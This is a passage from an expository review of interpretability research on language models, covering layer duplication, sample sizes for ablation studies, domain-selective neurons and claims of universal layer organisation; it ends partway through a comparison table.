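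In Qwen3.5-27B, repeating layer 33 alone gave 94% of the largest emotional-intelligence gain on the frontier. Ng also sees this as confirmation, because it points to a small core around layers 30 to 34. But a hypothesis that fits both "only whole blocks work" and "one layer is nearly enough" does not predict much. The two models may differ, but then the claim that circuits are a general property of transformers needs a definition of a circuit that covers both.

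He also offers more direct evidence from a fact and a poem, each in English and Chinese, whose vectors he compared at every layer of the model. In the middle layers, each text was most similar to its own translation. After he subtracted the average of the four vectors, those for texts in the same language with different content pointed in opposite directions. He infers that the model actively separates content from language. But subtracting the average makes the four vectors sum to zero. If they have equal lengths, their six pairwise similarities must then average −1/3, and if the two translation pairs have similarities close to 1, the other four must average close to −1. The opposition therefore follows from the subtraction, though the similarity between translations is a real observation from four texts.

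The intact model may sometimes give its answer in the wrong form, a much simpler cause that could produce nearly the same gain whether one layer or eight are repeated. The example command in Ng's code repository, *RYS*, limits each answer to 64 new tokens. If the intact model reached this limit before finishing its answers on some scenarios and the altered models did not, every successful arrangement would gain about the same amount. Counting the unreadable answers would settle this, but it requires running the models again, because the repository contains the code and all four question sets but not Ng's earlier runs.

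Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues found the same cause in a related case. Ng's work prompted their study, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, in which they searched for arrangements of skipped and repeated layers that would make a model answer mathematics problems correctly. In the middle column below, a problem counts as solved if any arrangement in the search solved it. For the last column, they used training and validation questions to choose one arrangement for each difficulty level, then tested it on 500 new problems.

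| Model and difficulty | Intact | Best arrangement for each problem | One arrangement, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, easiest | 48.2% | 88.5% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, second easiest | 46.0% | 86.9% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, easiest | 63.2% | 97.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, second easiest | 51.6% | 96.3% | 62.0% |

The apparent 40-point gain for Qwen3-8B vanished. The 10-point gain for Qwen3-32B is too large to be sampling error, since the standard error with 500 problems is about 2.2 points. Westerhoff and colleagues traced that gain to the limit of 50 tokens per answer. The rearranged model more often stated its answer before reaching the limit. They also examined a small network that an earlier team had trained to choose an arrangement for each problem. It had raised accuracy only where the original prompt led models to format their answers badly, and the gain disappeared with a better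 prompt.

Similar caution applies to *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, a replication on Devstral-24B that used 50 questions per benchmark. The logical deduction gain is 6.4 standard errors, too large to be luck, but the gains on GSM8K (0.48 to 0.64) and MBPP (0.72 to 0.78) are only 1.6 and 0.7 standard errors. The logical deduction problems offer three, five or seven options, however, so the intact model's score of 0.22 is close to guessing and may reflect a formatting fault. *RYS on small language models*, by john-broadway, presents the only one of 63 arrangements of Qwen3-32B that improved mathematics, emotional intelligence and reasoning together. If repeating layers had only random effects and the three scores varied independently, about eight of the 63 would have improved all three.

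Even a genuine improvement in reasoning might not come from a discrete unit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, regard each layer as one step in a gradual refinement of the residual stream. Running a block twice usually lowered scores in their experiments, which they attribute to the stream moving further than later layers had learned to expect. They therefore took *K* smaller steps, replacing the stream *x* each time with

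*x* + (*g*(*x*) − *x*) / *K*,

where *g*(*x*) is the block's normal output. Variants of this raised the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 2.64 points and its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 2.01. These were among the best of 45 results. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so its gain is more than five standard errors and would survive a correction for 45 comparisons. GPQA's main set has 448, so its gain is about one standard error.

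On this view, the middle layers tolerate repetition because they all make small adjustments to the same kind of vector, and the blocks in Ng's maps need no sharp boundaries. The layers worth duplicating are not always in the middle. *Layer Duplication in LLMs* (Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar, 2025) reports that duplicating the attention blocks of the initial layers often improves performance. To support a claim about circuits, Ng would need to predict where a block begins and ends, then show on new questions that moving either boundary by a layer or two removes most of the gain. On his frontier, shrinking the block from eight layers to one lowered the emotional intelligence score by 0.006.

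### Choosing the number of questions

Researchers can work out how many questions they need before they ablate anything. They have to decide on the smallest loss worth detecting, *δ*, and on the chance of detecting it, usually 80%. They also need an estimate of *D*, the share of questions whose result will change, which they can get by trying a few ablations on about 100 questions. For right-or-wrong scores with one answer per question, Miller's formula becomes

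*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*D* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a single comparison at the 5% level and 3.85 for 420 comparisons with Bonferroni's correction, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. The table uses the values of *D* from ablations A and B above, with results rounded to the nearest ten questions.

| Loss to detect | *D* = 13%, one comparison | *D* = 13%, 420 comparisons | *D* = 53%, one comparison | *D* = 53%, 420 comparisons |
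|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 | 260 | 410 | 1,140 |
| 5 points | 400 | 1,120 | 1,660 | 4,640 |
| 3 points | 1,130 | 3,150 | 4,610 | 12,930 |

Detecting a difference between the losses on two benchmarks takes about twice as many questions per benchmark as detecting a loss of the same size on one. If a benchmark has too few questions, sampling several answers to each can help. In Miller's 198-question example, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Adding poor questions may not help. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's subjects distinguished differences between models from noise better than the full test did, and that subjects with many wrongly marked answers tended to do worst.

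Searching and confirming in two stages, as Ng did, can take much less computation than testing every comparison thoroughly. Suppose *D* is 13% and the aim is to find losses of 5 points among 420 comparisons. Testing all of them on 1,120 questions takes about 470,000 answers from ablated models. Alternatively, the researchers could use about 540 questions for each comparison and keep those that pass an uncorrected 5% test. If 30 pass, about 20 of them falsely, the researchers could test each of the 30 on 1,000 new questions and correct for 30 comparisons. The two stages together take about 255,000 answers. A real 5-point loss has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and so an 81% chance of passing both. If the researchers then report the second measurement for all 30, including those that failed, the search will not inflate their estimates.

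## A worked case: separate neurons for language and reasoning

A map of a network is more trustworthy if it predicts how damage affects tasks that nobody used to make it. Han and colleagues built their study around that test, disrupting the neurons that mattered most to one task and measuring accuracy on another, for every pair of their 46 tasks. They conclude that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning rely on largely distinct neurons, much as they rely on distinct networks in the human brain. They have good evidence that the neurons differ, though it is better for language than for social reasoning, and weaker evidence that the neurons carry out these four kinds of thinking.

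### The design

Neuroscientists have identified several brain networks that each respond more to one kind of mental work than to others. Han and colleagues chose four of these networks and assembled tasks that should depend on each.

| Domain | Brain network | Tasks | Example of a pair, with the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | 8 | The actresses (stand) / The actress (stands) |
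| Formal reasoning | Multiple demand network, active in many difficult tasks | 20 | 132 − 129 (3) / 130 − 129 (1) |
| Physical reasoning | Intuitive physics network | 9 | A torch shining on charcoal (absorbs) / on a steel blade (reflects) |
| Social reasoning | Theory of mind network, for reasoning about other minds | 9 | Ali won the competition (joyful) / lost it (sad) |

Nine of the formal tasks involve arithmetic, four involve logic, and seven involve code or simple algorithms. Most tasks have about 1,000 of these matched problems, known as minimal pairs.

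The researchers studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from four families (Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama). For each task, they used attribution patching to rank the MLP neurons by how much they helped the model prefer the right answer, and kept the top 0.1%. That was 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

They then compared the tasks in two ways. They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons in both tasks' sets by the number in at least one. They also used counterfactual ablation. While the model worked on a problem from a target task, they replaced the values of the neurons selected for a source task with those from the other version of that problem.

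The researchers always used different source and target tasks, because ablating a task's own neurons would trivially lower its score. Every loss they report therefore tests whether a localisation carries over to a second task, but without same-task results, nobody can calculate what share of the original effect carried over.

### What they found

The results below are averages over the six models, with losses in percentage points.

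| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss when other domains' neurons are disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| All pairs | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

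The 12.9% overlap within a domain means that two tasks have about 23% of their top neurons in common, and the 3.0% overlap across domains means about 6%. Two tasks in the same domain therefore have mostly different top neurons, so the language tasks, for example, do not all run on one set of language neurons. Tasks in different domains still share more neurons than chance would predict, since two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, a sixtieth of what Han and colleagues found across domains.

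The 25.9-point average depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. If each domain counts equally, the average losses are 19.1 points within domains and 2.4 across them. The ratio is still about eight to one, so the conclusion holds. The supplement uses both kinds of average without labelling them. Qwen2.5-32B's loss within domains is 24.0 points in one table and 18.3, the equally weighted average, in another.

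The last column matters most for ruling out a difference in fragility. The formal tasks lose only 1.9 points when the neurons of other domains are disrupted, so fragility cannot explain their loss of 32 points. The same reasoning applies to language in the other direction, so this is a strict double dissociation.

The evidence for social reasoning is much weaker. The researchers tested significance by shuffling the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times. This is a sensible method because it treats the task as the unit instead of counting 2,070 related pairs as independent results. The differences for social reasoning gave p-values of 0.074 and 0.146 in the two directions. Han and colleagues describe the effect as just short of significance and similar in relative size to the others, but 0.146 is too high to be called just short of significance. The averages also pool the other three domains,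 so they don't show whether physical and social reasoning are separate from each other.

The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and language neurons also appear in the early ones. Researchers who removed whole layers would damage several domains at once and could easily conclude that the network isn't divided by domain.

### What the supplement adds

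Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons. The overlaps below are averages over six models, while the losses come from Qwen2.5-32B alone, with equal weight for each domain.

| Neurons selected for each task | Overlap, within / across domains | Loss in points, within / across domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% / 2.4% | 15.0 / 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% / 3.0% | 18.3 / 2.0 |
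| 1% | 9.8% / 4.7% | 29.0 / 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% / 10.2% | 43.0 / 16.6 |

The difference remained significant at every threshold, but the ratio of losses fell from about 13 to 2.6. The researchers infer that the most influential neurons are the most specialised. They also point out that larger sets must overlap more for purely mathematical reasons. That explains only part of the change, because two random sets of 5% of the neurons would overlap by about 2.6%, well below the observed 10.2%. A model apparently has a few fairly selective neurons for each task and many more that contribute to several domains.

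Comparing ablation methods, also in Qwen2.5-32B, changes the interpretation more. Each cell gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain, with the loss on tasks in other domains in brackets.

| Domain | Values from the other version | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| Physical | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
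| Social | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

Every method gives the same pattern, but the losses within domains are less than half as large under mean or zero ablation, and in most cases much smaller still. Han and colleagues explain that mean ablation only removes evidence for the right answer, whereas inserting a value from the other version also adds evidence for the wrong one. The larger losses from inserted values show that these neurons can influence the answer. The loss under mean or zero ablation, which was 1.5 to 8.5 points, is a better measure of how much the model needs them. The model can usually answer without them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information or because later layers compensate.

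Two further controls address the suspicion that tasks share neurons because their prompts use similar words. The researchers measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways and asked a clustering method to sort the tasks into four groups. They scored each grouping from 0, for chance agreement with the intended domains, to 1, for perfect agreement. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of wording, a network that turns sentences into vectors according to their meaning, scored 0.39. In a regression that held this measure constant, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons, although the estimated effect was only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the three cruder measures. (The clustering method did not discover that there were four domains, because the researchers had told it how many groups to find.)

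The other control was GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of language pairs, but for 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social ones. Its neurons separated language from everything else but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Han and colleagues argue that if vocabulary alone produced the groups, GPT-2 should have shown them too, since it can represent the meanings of physical and social words.

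That argument is reasonable but not decisive. GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem, so it was barely using the detail that distinguished them. That might be why it fails to group the tasks, whatever produces the groups in a better model. The top 0.1% of its neurons is also only about 37 neurons, so any measure of overlap is noisy. A more informative baseline would be a model that answers the questions correctly by a known shortcut.

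### Reasoning or choosing the answer

The wording controls compare the prompts, but attribution patching identifies neurons that distinguish the two versions of a problem just before the model answers. Tasks with different wording can still depend on the same distinction. Five of the eight language tasks require the model to choose between a singular and a plural form. Six of the nine social tasks contrast something good with something bad, such as joy with sadness, helping with coercing, or moral with immoral. A neuron that responds to whether an event is pleasant could help the model with most of the social tasks without representing anyone's mind.

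*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports sharing of this narrower kind within language. If agreement tasks share units, a set of language tasks that mostly test agreement will look unified. It would be more surprising if the neurons for singular and plural forms also mattered for hypernymy, where the model has to continue "sapphires, and other" with "gems". An average over all the language tasks doesn't show whether they do.

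The minimal pairs rule out one simple version of this objection. A neuron that only signals that the answer should be a number has the same value for 132 − 129 and 130 − 129, so its attribution score is zero. But a neuron that helps the model write "3" instead of "1" would score highly on every task with such answers, even if earlier neurons had done all the subtraction.

The formal tasks offer some evidence against this explanation. They include sums written in digits and sums written in words, whose answers are written differently, but Han and colleagues found that arithmetic tasks in different formats used the same neurons. They also found that mathematics shared more neurons with code than with physical reasoning, although some of the code tasks have words as answers. The most useful figure would be the loss for the 254 formal pairs that combine different types of task, such as logic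 with code, because the average of 32.0 also includes pairs of very similar arithmetic tasks.

Shared templates are another possible cause. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same format, two solved examples followed by a new case. The researchers added the examples because the models did poorly without them. Three of the social tasks also have two solved examples, so the existing data allow a direct test. If the format matters, disrupting the neurons for those seven physical tasks should harm these three social tasks more than the other six. Han and colleagues have published their code and data, so anyone with enough computing power could check. A better test would change the form of the answers. The model could judge whether "86 + 15 = 101" is true and answer physics questions in the same yes-or-no format. Disrupting neurons for arithmetic should then still harm performance on the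 sum, even though its answer contains no number.

### What the study leaves out

Han and colleagues kept only the pairs for which the model answered both versions correctly, and dropped a task for any model that managed fewer than 60% of its pairs. This makes sense for finding the neurons behind a correct answer, but it means that an ablation cannot raise accuracy. Ablation B, from the discussion of sampling error, made 60 right answers wrong and 46 wrong answers right out of 200. The true loss was 7 points, but it would look like 46 points on the 130 questions that the model originally got right. The losses within domains may therefore overstate the effect on ordinary performance. The same filter applies to the losses across domains, so the half-point loss from disrupting language neurons is stronger evidence that they did little damage there, because no accidental improvements could have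 hidden it.

Han and colleagues report no ablation of random neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) includes that control for neurons associated with parts of speech in Llama-3. Ablating the key neurons changed the part of speech in 46.3% of cases for verbs and 22.3% for nouns, while ablating random neurons changed it in fewer than 5% of cases for either. For testing selectivity, however, Han and colleagues already have a better control in the comparison between tasks. The neurons for a logic task and those for a social task are equal in number, of the same type, mostly from similar depths and selected by the same procedure. Most random neurons would be unimportant, so it would be easy to show that ablating the selected neurons does more damage. Ablating random neurons would still help show how much of the 2.5-point loss across domains is general disruption.

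All 46 tasks measure whether the model gives a higher probability to one short answer than to another, and none requires it to write out its reasoning. The researchers also inspected some longer answers, including Qwen2.5-32B's comparisons of a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but reached wrong conclusions. This is only one question, and the researchers had to zero 5% of the neurons to make the effects visible, which is 50 times as many as in the main experiment and a threshold at which the domains are much less separate.

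They also examined only MLP neurons. The four domains could share most of their attention heads while using different neurons. The result therefore applies to MLP neurons at the last token before the answer, not to the whole network.

Finally, many of these tasks have never been given to people during brain scans. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and call their domain labels well-motivated hypotheses. The multiple demand network is also a poor model for a specialised module, since in humans it helps with demanding tasks of many kinds. If the neural network closely matched the brain, its neurons for formal reasoning would also matter for difficult physical and social problems. Disrupting them lowered scores in the other domains by only 3.0 points, which supports specialisation but makes this part of the analogy with the brain less exact.

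### Neurons that respond and neurons that matter

In an earlier study, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) started from the method that neuroscientists use to find the language network in people. They compared each unit's response to sentences with its response to lists of non-words, and selected the units with the most significant difference. Setting those units to zero impaired the models on language tasks. Han and colleagues report that the results were mixed when AlKhamissi's team extended the approach to reasoning.

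In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that these units form a language network. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. A search for large differences in activation tends to find such neurons, and zeroing them would damage language along with everything else. Ji and colleagues' keystone neurons show how severe that damage can be.

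This objection is stronger against the ablation than against the selection. A significance test divides the difference in response by how much the response varies, so multiplying a neuron's activations by 20 would leave its rank unchanged. But a very active neuron that also distinguishes sentences from non-words would still be selected, and zeroing it would be especially disruptive. Ablating control neurons matched for activation size would settle whether this explains the damage. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports another useful comparison, in which the units least active during a task are ablated, as well as random ones, in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. If ablating the least active units does as much harm as ablating the selected ones, the selection has not found what the task depends on.

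The different ways of selecting neurons may also explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with reasoning. A neuron can respond strongly to mathematical text without affecting the answer, and earlier experiments found similar neurons in image networks. Attribution patching accounts for each neuron's estimated effect on the answer, so it should leave out most such neurons.

### How much of the network to compare

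Hanna and colleagues found much less separation than Han and colleagues did. They tested a distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023). Formal linguistic competence covers grammar and word forms, while functional competence is what people need to do things with language, such as reason or recall facts. In people, the language network handles formal competence. If models are organised similarly, the formal tasks should rely on shared parts of the model that the functional tasks don't use.

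The researchers looked for the circuit behind each of ten main tasks in five models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They treated a model as a graph in which every attention head and MLP block sends its output to later ones, and estimated the importance of each connection. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carried values from a corrupted input. Their measure of preserved performance, called faithfulness, is

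*F* = (*m*C − *m*₀) / (*m* − *m*₀),

where *m* is the intact model's performance, *m*C is its performance with only the circuit intact, and *m*₀ is its performance when everything is corrupted. This is a test of whether the circuit is sufficient, which Han and colleagues did not run.

The median overlap was 15% between two formal circuits and 11% between a formal and a functional one. Every MLP block appeared in every circuit. On this evidence, the models had no unified language network.

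Formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 when the circuit and the task differed in kind. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks ended up together. The separation was clearer still when they repeated the analysis with whole components, or with single entries of the components' output vectors. They prefer cross-task faithfulness to overlap because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most.

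The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Han and colleagues found an overlap of only 9.9% among language tasks, lower than the 15% that Hanna and colleagues took as evidence against a unified network. The studies differ more in the overlap between language and other tasks, which was 1.0% for Han and colleagues and 11% for Hanna and colleagues. The size of the selected set probably accounts for much of this gap. A circuit that preserves 85% of performance has to include many parts of modest importance, and tasks tend to share these parts. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to 5% of neurons, the overlap within domains was 1.4 times the overlap across them, about the same ratio as 15% to 11%. The match may be partly luck, because one study measured neurons and the other connections, but one would expect a wider selection to bring the two overlaps closer together.

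The choice of tasks explains some of the rest. "Functional" covers abilities as different as recalling a capital city and working out which of two years is later, so there was little reason to expect one functional network. Three tasks that require tracking people or objects had an average overlap of 27%, and naming a country's capital had a 43% overlap with naming a capital's country. Grouping tasks more narrowly, as Han and colleagues did, brings the results closer together.

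Simple arithmetic and the comparison of years did not share an especially large part of their circuits in Llama-3 8B, although both would count as formal reasoning in the other study. This discrepancy could be due to the smaller model, the absence of instruction tuning, or the focus on connections instead of neurons. Running the neuron analysis on the same tasks in the same model would separate these possibilities.

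Studies that compare parts larger than neurons can miss the division altogether. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, compared whole weight matrices, seven to a layer, in three models of the Llama family. They took 174 multiple-choice datasets and asked ChatGPT 3.5 which cognitive skills each question required. They then pruned a model separately for each dataset and recorded what share of every matrix survived. They used both sets of results to link skills to matrices, then looked for clusters of each. The clusters of skills did not match standard categories such as memory or social cognition. The clusters of matrices had distinct mixtures of skills, but training only the matrices linked to a skill gave no clear advantage over training the same number of random ones. Bhandari and colleagues compare this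 looser organisation to the brains of birds and small mammals.

These results are at most weak evidence against separate neurons. If the neurons for language and social reasoning are in the same MLP blocks, whole matrices will look mixed even if each neuron serves only one of the two. The links between skills and matrices are also indirect. If every dataset labelled as requiring planning also required working memory to the same degree, the calculation would link both skills to exactly the same matrices, however the network works. The training experiment tests which parts can learn a skill, not which parts already perform it.

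### Carrying a localisation to a second task

Neurons that perform a function should matter on any task that needs it. Researchers can therefore select neurons using one task, then test the same neurons on a second task that needs the same function but has a different format. If the neurons don't matter on the second task, the localisation may still be correct for the first task, but it doesn't apply to the function in general.

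*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* shows that a lesion's effect on one prompt can fail to carry over to others. The researchers searched 11 models for sets of attention heads whose removal made a story or a set of instructions sound aphasic, and succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. They then gave the lesioned models other prompts, such as a request to describe a childhood memory. A classifier found the intended type of aphasia in only one of 184 answers from models with lesions meant to produce Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia.

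The lesions still impaired the models on the new prompts. A language model used as a judge found a median of 2.7 of 19 signs of aphasia in each answer, compared with none for the intact models. The number of correct short answers fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15, and on two MMLU subjects the probability of the right letter typically fell to about 41% of its previous value. The heads mattered for language in general, but damaging them produced a resemblance to a particular aphasia only in the one answer used to find them.

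This is to be expected when a lesion is selected for its effect on a single piece of text. The search accepted a set of heads if the classifier gave the desired type a probability above 0.5 for one deterministic answer. Restoring any single head often undid the effect, but 80% of the resulting answers were scrambled, neither aphasic nor normal. If a lesion produces a particular symptom only when every head in it is missing, the symptom is more likely to be an accident of that search than evidence of a mechanism for grammar.

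Another method from the same project carried over better to new prompts. The researchers averaged a model's internal vectors over transcripts of patients and subtracted the average for healthy speakers. Adding the resulting direction to the residual stream produced the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for the lesions in the same models. The direction came from dozens or hundreds of transcripts, so it was less likely to fit the peculiarities of one answer. It also wasn't confined to a set of heads.

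The study by Han and colleagues falls between these extremes. They ranked neurons by their summed effect over hundreds or thousands of problems, and the ranking predicted losses on other tasks. It did so best for formal reasoning, where many of the tasks closely resemble each other, and worst for social reasoning. The failure of the aphasia lesions does not contradict this, because both types of aphasia are disorders of language. The heads in the two kinds of lesion overlapped three times as much as expected by chance, which fits the view that language functions share many components.

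### Which of the five claims hold

The evidence that these neurons affect the scores is very strong. Han and colleagues measured the effect in six models on thousands of problems, and they used three ablation methods on one of the models.

The claim of selectivity is strong for language and formal reasoning, where disrupting a domain's own neurons did more than ten times as much damage as disrupting any other domain's. It is moderately strong for physical reasoning, where the ratio was about four, and weak for social reasoning. The claim applies to short answers and to the most influential 0.1% of neurons, and the selectivity weakens as more neurons are included.

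Localisation has less support. The selected neurons are few and easy to identify, but the model keeps most of its accuracy when they are set to their average values. Nobody has shown that they are sufficient for any of the four functions. Hanna and colleagues tested circuits for sufficiency and found that a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another.

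The evidence for a functional organisation is moderate. Tasks that neuroscientists would group together share more of their most influential neurons, and the two most careful studies agree that language tasks resemble one another more than they resemble reasoning tasks when the comparison accounts for the neurons' importance. However, the sets of neurons overlap and differ only in degree, so the results do not justify the word "modular". It is also unclear whether the groups reflect kinds of reasoning or kinds of answer, and the match with the human brain depends on labels that researchers assigned in advance.

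None of this establishes universality, although the agreement among six models makes it unlikely that the pattern is a quirk of one of them.

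## What a claim of universal organisation needs

The six models Han and colleagues studied could be evidence for a claim about intelligent systems in general, or for a narrower one about large transformers trained on text. To judge either claim, readers need to know which networks it covers and what result in one of them would count as an exception.

### What can vary

A map of a network may survive one kind of change and not another.

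| What varies | Example of a comparison |
|---|---|
| Training seed | Two copies of a model, trained from different random starting weights |
| Size | Pythia with 410 million and with 6.9 billion parameters |
| Family | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B |
| Architecture | An ordinary transformer and a hybrid with linear attention |
| Training data | Two copies of a model, one trained on web text and one on code |
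| Later training | Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction tuning |
| Task | School arithmetic problems and competition mathematics |
| Intervention | Skipping a layer and replacing its output with an average |

Evidence about one model family is weak evidence about others. Choe, Cho and colleagues point out in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that most of the evidence for early MLP blocks being key contributors to factual recall came from GPT-style models, so it was unclear whether this held for other families.

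It also matters which feature of the map is supposed to be universal. Every model could have a layer that matters much more for mathematics than for trivia, even if that layer is not always about 85% of the way through the network.

### Four stages in 16 models

One of the broadest candidates for a universal claim concerns depth. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They skipped one layer at a time, or swapped it with its neighbour, and checked how often the model still ranked the same token first. Their main results come from the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, and they report similar trends in the others.

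The models kept 72 to 95% of their top predictions when a layer was removed or swapped with its neighbour. That range cannot include the first layer, because either change to it was catastrophic in every model. In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than removing one, which suggests that the order of some operations there hardly matters. Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages.

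| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins tokens into words and names | Early attention heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and the first layer is vital |
| Feature engineering | Works out meanings from context | Probes identify the sense of an ambiguous word best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns meanings into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
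| Residual sharpening | Rules out unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress particular tokens multiply in the last layers |

Ablation provides only a small part of this evidence. It separates the ends of the network from a robust middle, but the second and third stages both fall within that middle. The evidence for the boundary between them comes from probes, neuron counts and the model's provisional prediction at each layer.

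The models also differ in ways the hypothesis neither predicts nor excludes. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic for some models, while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The best Phi models had five to eight times as many promoting and suppressing neurons per layer as GPT-2. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may belong to several stages. This makes it hard to say what a model without the four stages would look like. One of their tables calls the stages "universal", but the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, more accurately presents them as a hypothesis.

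### Critical layers for mathematics

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, make a narrower claim that is easier to test. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and three models derived from each: one trained to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's answers (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They zeroed one layer at a time and tested each model on 1,000 GSM8K problems, 500 harder mathematics problems and 1,000 TriviaQA trivia questions.

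In the Qwen models, removing layer 23 lowered mathematics accuracy far more than removing any other layer, except those near the start of the network. In the Llama models, the critical layers were mostly 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer typically lowered accuracy by 60 to 80%, and the pattern held at all five levels of difficulty. On TriviaQA, the worst removal lowered accuracy by only 10 to 30%.

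This is good evidence that later training leaves the critical layers where they were, at least in these two families. But their location is not universal. Layer 23 (counting from 0) is 85% of the way through Qwen, while layers 15 and 18 are 48% and 58% of the way through Llama. The parts of a critical layer that matter also differ. Removing only the MLP block of Llama's layer 18 did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, but in Qwen's layer 23 the attention block mattered as well.

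The length of the answers only partly explains the contrast with trivia. Two of the four Llama models also received a prompt to think step by step on the trivia questions and still had no critical layer. However, the trivia scoring rule accepted the right answer anywhere in the response, so a damaged model had more chances to score.

It is also unclear whether these layers serve mathematical reasoning or just calculation. Nepal and colleagues asked how many hours someone needs to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly calculated 0.4 pages per minute, then divided 120 by 0.4 and got 2,400. Without layer 15, Llama divided 20 by 8 and got 4. In both answers the steps were sensible but the arithmetic was wrong. One answer from each model is weak evidence, but marking the steps and the calculations separately in all the answers would settle the question.

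### Recall early, reasoning deep

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from only one model, although its abstract reports that early and middle layers support recall and deeper layers support reasoning "across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families". Its method section says that all analysis used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as models for future work.

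Even in that model, the layers don't fit the description well. The researchers compared activations on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, then listed the layers that consistently favoured one kind. Fifteen layers between 3 and 25 favoured recall. Only layers 1, 2 and 18 favoured reasoning, and two of those are at the start of the network.

They also disabled parts of the model.

| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
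|---|---|---|
| Recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

This is the right design for a double dissociation, and it includes a random control. But 15% of 30 questions is only four or five answers. Even if five answers changed, all from right to wrong, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06.

Some of the questions also test something other than reasoning. One asks which continent Paris is in, after stating that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe. The matching recall question asks for the capital of France. The model can copy the first answer from the prompt but has to remember the second. A difference between results on the two questions could therefore reflect where the model gets its information.

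### Where the maps disagree

Studies that use other methods and models locate mathematics or reasoning in other parts of the network. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses game theory to divide credit among the experts (alternative MLP blocks) in a mixture-of-experts model. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) strengthens neurons instead of disabling them and looks for the layer where this helps most. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) skips layers in models that take both images and text.

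| Study | Network | Location of mathematics or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and descendants, layers 0–27 | Layer 23 |
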